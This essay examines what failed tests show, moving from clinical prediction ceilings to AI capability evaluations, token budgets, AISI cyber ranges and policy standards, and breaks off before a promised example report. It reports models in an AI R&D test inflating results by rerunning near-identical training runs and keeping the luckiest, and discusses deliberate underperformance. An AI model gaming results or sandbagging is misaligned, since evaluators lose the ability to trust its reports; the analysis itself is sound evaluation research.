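This question matters to hospitals when a prediction model performs poorly, because they can pay for a better model or for better measurements. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) try to tell them which to choose. They score models by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on patients with the condition and its accuracy on patients without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The learner gap is their term for the difference between a model's score and the best possible score from the same measurements.

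They estimate the best possible score from a model's own probabilities for held-out patients. If q is the probability that a patient has the condition, adjusted as if half of all patients had it, then

estimated ceiling = ½ × (1 + average of |2q − 1|)

The estimate assumes that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Chowdhury and colleagues add two checks. They shuffle the labels to see how far the estimate rises above 0.5 when there is no signal, and they train on a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the data to see whether the estimate has stopped rising.

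The audit covered hospital readmissions, a telephone survey on diabetes and a health survey that measured blood sugar, with more than 360,000 records in total. The table compares logistic regression, which combines the inputs linearly, with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

| Prediction | Logistic regression: score | Its estimated ceiling | Gradient boosting: score | Its estimated ceiling |
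|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.6016 | 0.6055 | 0.6223 | 0.6225 |
| Diabetes | 0.7461 | 0.7481 | 0.7518 | 0.7522 |
| High blood sugar | 0.7426 | 0.7461 | 0.7541 | 0.7623 |

Gradient boosting almost reaches its estimated ceiling for readmission and diabetes, and Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the recorded variables are what limit the predictions. But gradient boosting also beats the ceiling estimated from logistic regression in every row. A hospital that had audited only logistic regression would have found a tiny learner gap and might have stopped looking for a better model.

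If a model's probabilities are reliable, the gap between its accuracy and its estimated ceiling will almost always be small. Suppose the model gives a patient a 70 percent chance of having the condition. If such probabilities are correct on average, guessing "yes" will be right 70 percent of the time. The estimated ceiling is the average of this expected accuracy over all patients. For example, a linear model given an XOR problem would predict a probability of 50 percent every time, so its accuracy and its ceiling would both be 0.5 and the audit would show no gap.

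Chowdhury and colleagues answer a similar worry by citing neural networks with learner gaps of 0.16 and 0.19. Those networks ranked patients well but converted the rankings into poor yes-or-no decisions. The audit can evidently detect that fault, but this does not show that it can detect a signal a model has missed. The researchers do acknowledge that an inadequate model makes the estimated ceiling too low, and they call the readmission figure a lower bound because it was still rising with more data.

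Comparing the ceilings for different measurements is more useful. For high blood sugar, the estimated ceiling was 0.711 with questionnaire answers alone, 0.715 with physical and laboratory measurements alone, and 0.762 with both. Replacing logistic regression with gradient boosting raised the actual score by only about 0.01. Combining the two kinds of measurement helped more than any other change tested, and this holds even if a better model could raise all three ceilings.

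### When absence can be shown

People can sometimes show that a signal is absent without testing any model, because they know how the target was generated. In a randomised trial, for example, doctors might record each patient's age, weight and test results before a coin toss decides who gets the drug. No model, however large, can use those records to predict the assignments better than chance. If one appears to do so on enough new patients, either the randomisation went wrong or later information got into the records.

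The timing of the records matters, because side effects noted a week later could easily reveal who took the drug. The source of the randomness also matters, because someone who knew the seed of a pseudorandom generator could predict every assignment it made.

Knowing how the inputs were produced can help researchers set a partial limit. Chowdhury and colleagues consider a fault that replaces some records with unrelated content. If the fault affects a known share α of records, at random and equally often for patients with and without the condition, balanced accuracy cannot exceed 1 − α/2. With 30 percent of records replaced, no model can score above 0.85. However, researchers who knew only that the best possible score was 0.85 could not work out the share of replaced records. It could be anything from zero to 30 percent, because the original records might not have fully determined the condition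 either.

A proof can also show that no path carries information from input to target. A software engineer can sometimes trace every instruction in a program and prove that a password never affects the message the program displays. The proof also has to rule out a common cause. If the program's user chose both the password and the message, one might help predict the other without affecting it. The proof covers only the outputs the engineer traced, so the password might still affect the program's running time, which an attacker could measure.

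The maize breeder has no proof of this kind. Gene activity affects growth, and soil and weather affect both, so a leaf sample could carry information about height in many ways. Without a reason to rule all of these out, the breeder can only ask how large the signal is, and any upper limit will depend on assumptions about the signal's form.

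## Failed capability tests of AI systems and the limits placed on them

Developers and governments want an upper limit on what an AI model can do to help them decide whether it is safe to release, but they usually have only a list of tasks that the model failed. In a capability test, a trained model attempts a task, such as repairing a program or attacking a practice computer network. The signal is the model's ability to do the task. The test is the task together with its prompt, its tools, the number of attempts and the inference compute, which is the amount of computation the model may use. Testers often measure inference compute in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A program called a harness runs the model's commands and returns the results.

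Like the password-locked models, an ordinary model may fail a task it could do, perhaps because of an unclear prompt, a missing tool or too few tokens. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an explanation of how the testers drew those capabilities out.

In the maize breeder's test, the signal belonged to the plants, so a newer learning algorithm changed only the test. In a capability test, the signal belongs to the model. A better harness changes the test and may reveal an ability the model had all along, but a newer model changes the thing tested. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's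 hardest simulated network, while two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. These successes show that a language model can do the task, but they are not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had an ability its testers missed. To look for one, the testers would have to run GPT-5.6 Sol again with more tokens or better tools.

Further training makes it harder to tell whether a model already had an ability. A few examples may bring out an existing ability, but many thousands may teach the model a new one, much as a large probe can learn a task that the network never performed.

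### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

Most published scores come from a single inference compute budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores rise as that budget increases. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Together, the results cover 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

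Each attempt at the five main benchmarks had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens. When an attempt's history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so that the attempt could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second language model ended the attempt after three or more answers in a row that meant the same thing. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

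The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the gain is from the top of the range. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
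| TerminalBench: 86 command-line tasks | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software repairs | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench: 100 hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to rise beyond the usual token budgets. That is fair for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small largely because the budget increase was small. Their limit of 10 million tokens was only 1.4 times the largest usual budget. Scores rose nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as they did on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

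They call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase. By this standard the benchmarks differed greatly:

- **Cybersecurity tasks.** On 71 short tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flattened at a low score and the newer Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.
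- **FrontierMath.** The two oldest models flattened early, while most later ones kept improving up to larger budgets.
- **Humanity's Last Exam.** No model flattened within the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of the six did so before 5 million.
- **SWE-Bench Pro.** Some curves flattened and others did not, with no clear pattern.
- **HealthBench.** All six models flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens.

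The result for a single model can depend on one or two attempts. With five attempts at each of 100 questions, a curve counts as still rising if there are at least two late successes. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so one late success was enough. Some of those problems may also have been in the models' training data.

Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably. They used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but this pattern was less consistent. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's, which makes progress look slower than it is.

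These results all come from one simple harness. McFadyen and colleagues did not try methods that branch into several approaches or check partial solutions, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

### Being told when an answer is right

Someone who uses a model to answer a hard question can seldom tell it whether each attempt is correct. If the extra submissions helped only because the harness marked them, the higher scores would overstate what the model could do alone. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score on a model's first submission with the best score it reached after resubmitting:

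| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, points | Gain with feedback, points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, most of the gain depended on feedback, and models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, many of them short answers. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing, but a model that learns its answer is wrong can still rule it out and try the next most plausible one. Such feedback is more realistic in programming, where a model can often run tests on its own code.

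Even the gains without feedback include some outside help, because a correct submission counted as a success even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it.

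Producing a right answer and recognising it are separate abilities, and a harness can fail at either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, separate them with a simple identity:

P(correct submission) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(choosing a correct one, if there is one)

Five inexpensive models each wrote up to three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. When each model judged its own programs and chose one to submit, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions from the same programs. The judging method also did worse than a single answer, which was correct 419 times with a quarter of the token limit.

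Part of the loss occurred because the harness submitted nothing when the judge returned no usable choice, which was unrelated to programming ability. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in these cases, they recovered 61 correct submissions.

A similar problem reduced scores to almost zero on another benchmark, where models had to carry out tasks in simulated apps. MiniMax M2.5 completed 12 percent of 160 tasks when it worked directly, but when it first had to draft several plans and choose one, it completed one task with the smaller budget and none with the larger. Yang and colleagues found that a stage of this procedure failed in as many as 159 of the 160 cases. They conclude that such scores mainly measure how reliably the model worked with the interface, and so are weak evidence of whether comparing plans would have helped. A tester who saw only the result from the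 larger budget might easily have mistaken it for a lack of ability.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

A fixed token budget is more likely to cut off long tasks than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), a companion to the work by McFadyen and colleagues, compares how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any AI agent has needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The tokens needed grow roughly as h^b, where h is the human time and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. Because the comparison counts only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, wasted effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Long tasks contain more work, so a budget that is ample for a ten-minute task may stop an agent halfway through a ten-hour one.

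About 8 percent of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed close to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. The study also mentions results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

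The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human. AISI estimates that this horizon is roughly 2 hours for frontier models with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the horizon was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

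The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the numbers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) states that the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and most of the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements.

The number of tokens was probably not the only obstacle. If it had been, the power law implies that the 20-fold increase in the token budget would have made the horizon 20 to 72 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. Longer tasks may be harder in other ways, or the task set may contain too few of them to show the full increase.

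With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI removed the cap. The model and the task were the same, so its failures on that task came from the token budget. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap. This seems inconsistent with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at the same budget, but the time a task takes a human only roughly predicts the tokens a model needs.

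AISI knows that the token cap understates what models can do, but still uses it to track progress. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon, and a constant token budget makes models from different years comparable. A capped score can be useful for comparing two models even if it is a poor estimate of what either could do with more tokens.

### Flat curves and minimum informative budgets

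AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it would find by raising a model's token budget until the model's reach, the set of tasks it can solve, stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky guesses. A failure below the minimum informative budget may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. A failure above it is better evidence about the model, because more tokens of the same kind would not have helped.

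HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the models could use 10 million, so a low token limit does not explain every failure. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model giving medical advice in a benchmark has no patient to observe, so it cannot check whether the advice worked.

But the models hardly used the 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, at least 99.5 percent of attempts ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The flat curve therefore shows that the models soon had nothing new to submit, but it leaves open what several million tokens of further work would have achieved. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the attempts without feedback used their entire budget.

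Dividing the same total budget among several attempts can also change the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten independent attempts, each with a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any one succeeded. The success rate rose from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, where they counted any score above the median as a success, and from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains assume that someone can pick out the best of the ten answers. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten short attempts, probably because a tenth of the budget was too little for the harder problems.

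A performance curve that flattens over one long session may rise again when the testers start afresh. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions against one another, as chess players are rated, and proves that the rating from repeated independent attempts rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Agents working in one long session improved no faster than this after the first few times they had to condense their history, and with larger budgets it worked better to run more sessions in parallel.

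The right budget also varies between models. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the physical layout of circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash hit the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did, so the difference between their scores is partly due to the limit. Extra resources would not necessarily close such a gap. The larger GLM-5.3 used three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra but averaged 0.48, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 0.75.

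Some curves never flatten, so they have no minimum informative budget. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, adds that a curve can depend on how much time or money the agent expects to have. A person with a week for a job plans it differently from someone with a day. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves from the points at which long attempts first succeeded, so a model told it had only a million tokens might have done better or worse at that budget than its curve shows. METR does not know how large this effect is.

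A flat stretch also does not rule out a later rise like the one in the parity experiments. An agent might spend millions of tokens on a wrong approach before it finds a right one. Testers can reduce the chance of missing such a rise by extending the budget well past the point where the curve seems to level off, but this takes more and more compute.

Rare successes are expensive to rule out. If a model solves a task in 1 percent of attempts, five attempts will include a success only about 5 percent of the time. Testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. In March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average, so 300 attempts at a single task would cost about $3,000, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a series of attempts once the estimated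 success rate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned attempts. AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find, so the tool requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1 percent.

Testing only the newest model does not solve the problem, because an older model may still be able to do a task that the newest one fails. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set, even though they did better on average. This counts against the assumption that abilities only accumulate, which would allow testers to treat each new model's failures as limits on all earlier models.

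### Cooling Tower, a test blocked before the end

In some tests, a model fails before it reaches the part that measures the ability in question. AISI's Cooling Tower is a simulated network that contains both ordinary office computing and operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of the model got stuck in the ordinary computing sections and could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

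The model never reached the industrial part, so the test had almost no power to detect an ability there. More attempts would not have helped if each had stopped at the same obstacle. The result was much better evidence about the model's ability to complete the whole exercise, which requires both parts. However, AISI expected scores on its simulated networks to keep rising beyond the limit of 100 million tokens.

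In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This success does not show whether the early version could have handled the industrial systems. AISI could have tested this by starting the early version at the industrial part, with the access it would have gained by completing the preceding sections.

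## From one failed test to the claim that AI cannot do a task

People could describe the early Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower by saying that its attempts failed, that this model cannot complete the network, that current AI cannot, or that no AI ever will. AISI observed only the failed attempts, so each of the other three claims needs a further premise.

| Claim | Extra premise it needs |
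|---|---|
| This run failed | The scoring was correct and the task had a solution |
| This model lacks the ability | Other reasonable prompts, tools and budgets would not have brought the ability out |
| Current AI lacks it | The tests covered the models most likely to have it, and were adequate for each of them |
| No AI could have it | Something about the task rules out every possible system |

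Repeating the run does little to support the claim about the model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat a score as the sum of several parts:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Averaging over many runs removes only the random error. If a model could score 60 but a bad setting lowers its score by 25 points, a thousand runs will give a very precise average of 35.

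A task may also need several skills, and a failure does not show which was missing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

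A list of failed models, however long, doesn't show that no AI could do a task, because that claim also covers systems nobody has built. The claim needs a reason that applies to those systems too. Randomisation is such a reason when the task is predicting who will get the drug in a trial.

If one model does the task, its success refutes the claims that current AI cannot do it and that no possible AI could, but it doesn't show whether any other model can.

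### Claims about "AI" in published studies

Many researchers test one model and write about AI in general. For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor collected 18,574 papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of them, they compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

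The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the others. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, or researchers who record the date may be more likely to use a recent model. By either figure, the tested models were behind the best available ones.

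An estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of about the models tested. Only 21.2 percent of the full texts about reasoning models, which can write out a long chain of thought before they answer, stated whether the researchers had turned the reasoning on.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many of the reported failures a newer model would have avoided. If a 2026 paper reports that GPT-4o mini made poor diagnoses, that finding still holds for GPT-4o mini. The best models of 2026 may make poor diagnoses too, but the paper gives a doctor little reason to think so.

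*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with unusually good data. The researchers ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields and found that the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records. They concluded that "current LLM-based agents" do not reason as scientists do, and that better harnesses alone cannot fix this. But they had tested only three models, one of them a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with two harnesses.

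The number of runs makes the 68 percent figure precise for the three models tested, but doesn't show that it holds for others. The paper's analysis gives a reason for caution, since performance depended far more on the choice of model than on the choice of harness. Still, the three models differed a good deal in ability and had similar patterns of reasoning, so the weakness may well have been common in early 2026. The claim about harnesses is harder to defend because only two were tested.

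A claim about current AI can also be true when it is written and become false later. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Someone who wrote earlier that AI models gained little from practice on this test could have been right at the time, but if they didn't include a date and a list of models, their claim would misinform a later reader.

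### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) set off a public argument about what a failed test of reasoning models meant. The researchers, a group at Apple, gave the models four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

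The models had to list every move. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size of puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which varied between models and puzzles. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far below the token limit. For the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers, Shojaee and colleagues put a correct procedure in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it, but this did not help.

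"The Illusion of Thinking" suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from five reasoning models and four puzzles, which the paper acknowledged cover only a narrow slice of reasoning. Even for a single model and puzzle, no success in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

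*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised three main objections. The most damaging was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles and marked models as failing them. Because it can be proved that no AI could solve these puzzles, the failures provide no information about AI.

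Lawsen also pointed to the token limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the 4,095 moves for 12 discs fit into 64,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves for 13 discs do not. However, most models collapsed before nine discs, and eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models had stopped early to keep their answers short, citing an output that gave "to avoid making this too long" as the reason for stopping. Some models probably did stop for that reason, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made plain mistakes, typically around move 100 with ten discs and before move 50 with twelve.

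The remaining objection was about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and nearly all the programs were correct, although there were too few trials for a firm estimate. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise. The result also fits the original finding that models failed to carry out the procedure even when they were given it.

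A small, constant error rate could produce much of the apparent collapse. A model that gets each move wrong 1 percent of the time will solve the puzzle with five discs 73 percent of the time, with eight discs 8 percent of the time, and with ten discs about once in 30,000 attempts. Its success rate falls because more discs require more moves, even though it is equally reliable at every move. But a constant error rate cannot be the full explanation, because it would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong sooner with twelve discs than with ten.

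*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles. When the researchers let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, they still began to fail at around eight discs. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution.

That success is less dramatic than it sounds. With so many pairs, the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people, and a boat that size allows an easy method in which two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and the steps repeat. The smaller boats in the original study force the solver to split pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves, and the success with large boats does not explain that failure.

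| Reported failure | How it stands after the objections |
|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs | Void, because no solution exists |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more discs | Uninformative, because the list of moves exceeds the token limit |
| Tower of Hanoi, about 8 to 12 discs | Survives for models that write out the moves without running code |
| River Crossing, three pairs | Survives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet; puzzles of this kind may have been rare in its training data |

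Some reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. An engineer who planned to use one without a code tool had good reason to take this seriously. But neither the original experiments nor the replication gave much reason to expect the same problem in later models, let alone to infer a fundamental barrier.

### Two failures by GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed two demanding tests whose results appeared in late 2026. Newer models then did better on both, but the two improvements mean different things.

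*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

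Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the luckiest. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If Epoch had accepted the models' accounts, it would have reported a false success.

Epoch then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Neither model matched the original result. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, so its score is not evidence that it could have invented the method. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but stopped after several discouraging experiments.

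In these later failures, having the answer was not enough to make it work, so a model with an equally good idea of its own might fail too. The test therefore had little power to show whether Sol and Fable 5 lacked ideas, though it was a better test of the whole job, from having the idea to making it work. Cooling Tower similarly could not show whether an early Mythos Preview lacked skill with industrial systems.

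Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. One training method is a small sample, but their conclusion needs less evidence than most claims about what AI cannot do. To automate a field, AI has to do every necessary part of it, so a persistent failure at one such part would be enough to support the conclusion. They would still need to show that the failure persists on other projects and with larger budgets, and they plan to repeat the test.

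Sol's other failure was on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said AISI had expected it to hold for much longer.

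GPT-6 Astra's success shows that current AI can break into such a network, but it does not contradict the result for Sol, which is a different model. Someone who had tested only Sol and concluded that AI could not do this would have been wrong, even if Sol itself could not.

Astra's success makes Sol's failure more informative, because it shows that Zero Energy had a solution. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in, so after *The Illusion of Thinking*, a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether one existed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls Sol the control model, but Astra served equally well as a control for Sol.

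Other evidence points to a real difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown security flaws that Sol missed, although most of the medium and hard challenges went unsolved by either model.

A configuration error on Zero Energy gave the Astra models access to internal resources that AISI had meant to block, so their success may overstate what they could do without that access. Sol might have succeeded with more inference compute. In AISI's earlier tests on two other simulated networks, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

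### Decisions that rest on a failure

Developers use null results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and the two smaller models in its family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI judged that none of them had reached that level in AI self-improvement, so this part of the decision relied on what the models had failed to do.

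Several policies now set standards for how hard testers should try before they conclude that a model cannot do a task. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate everything a relevant attacker could get out of the model. Testers should use the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a similar standard, under which testers should consider the fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use.

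The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models of companies that sign it. These companies commit to using state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's abilities and minimise the risk of missing one, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They can adjust inference compute, tools and prompts, and train the model further. At a minimum, their elicitation has to match what people likely to misuse the model could do, and how the companies expect customers to use it.

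These rules about effort are sensible, but they do not establish a test's power. Testers can use the best known methods and still not know how often those methods miss an ability, so it is worth planting abilities to find out.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how it treated certain runs. R&D World reports that when METR discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of its figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The estimate could not have supported that conclusion by itself, so METR must have relied on other evidence. It had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to OpenAI's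 answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose missing a dangerous ability would be 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless model. A developer should then keep the restrictions unless the probability that the model has the ability is below 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If that probability was 50 percent before the test, a failed test lowers it enough only if the test has a power of just over 0.95. If it was 10 percent, a power of about 0.6 is enough. These figures assume the same 5 percent false-positive rate as before.

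The relative harm of a missed ability and a false alarm is hard to estimate and differs between decisions. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the parameters permanently loses those options, so a missed ability does more harm and the developer needs stronger evidence before release. False alarms also do harm, because restrictions on a model that is good at finding security flaws keep it from people who want to fix them.

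Some decisions do not require strenuous elicitation. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant wants to know how it performs with the prompts and tools its doctors will use. If it fails in that setting, the hospital has a good reason not to buy it, even if an expert, given a week, could get correct answers from the same model.

### Wording a null result

Headlines tend to omit the conditions of a test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* has a careful subtitle that describes the work as early evidence from two case studies, but people who repeat the title may leave the subtitle out. The word "yet" implies that the claim could stop being true, but the title doesn't include the date or the models tested, which a reader would need to check it.

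Researchers have proposed forms to make test conditions harder to omit. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a checklist of 13 items about the model and its settings, and Jo and Wilson an "Evaluation Card" on which testers explain how they infer an ability from a score. AISI's comparison of open models already reports much of this in prose, including the number of tasks, the five attempts at each and the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI adds that it did not tailor its methods to the open models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

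A good report of a failure can be short. Here is one for an invented model and network:

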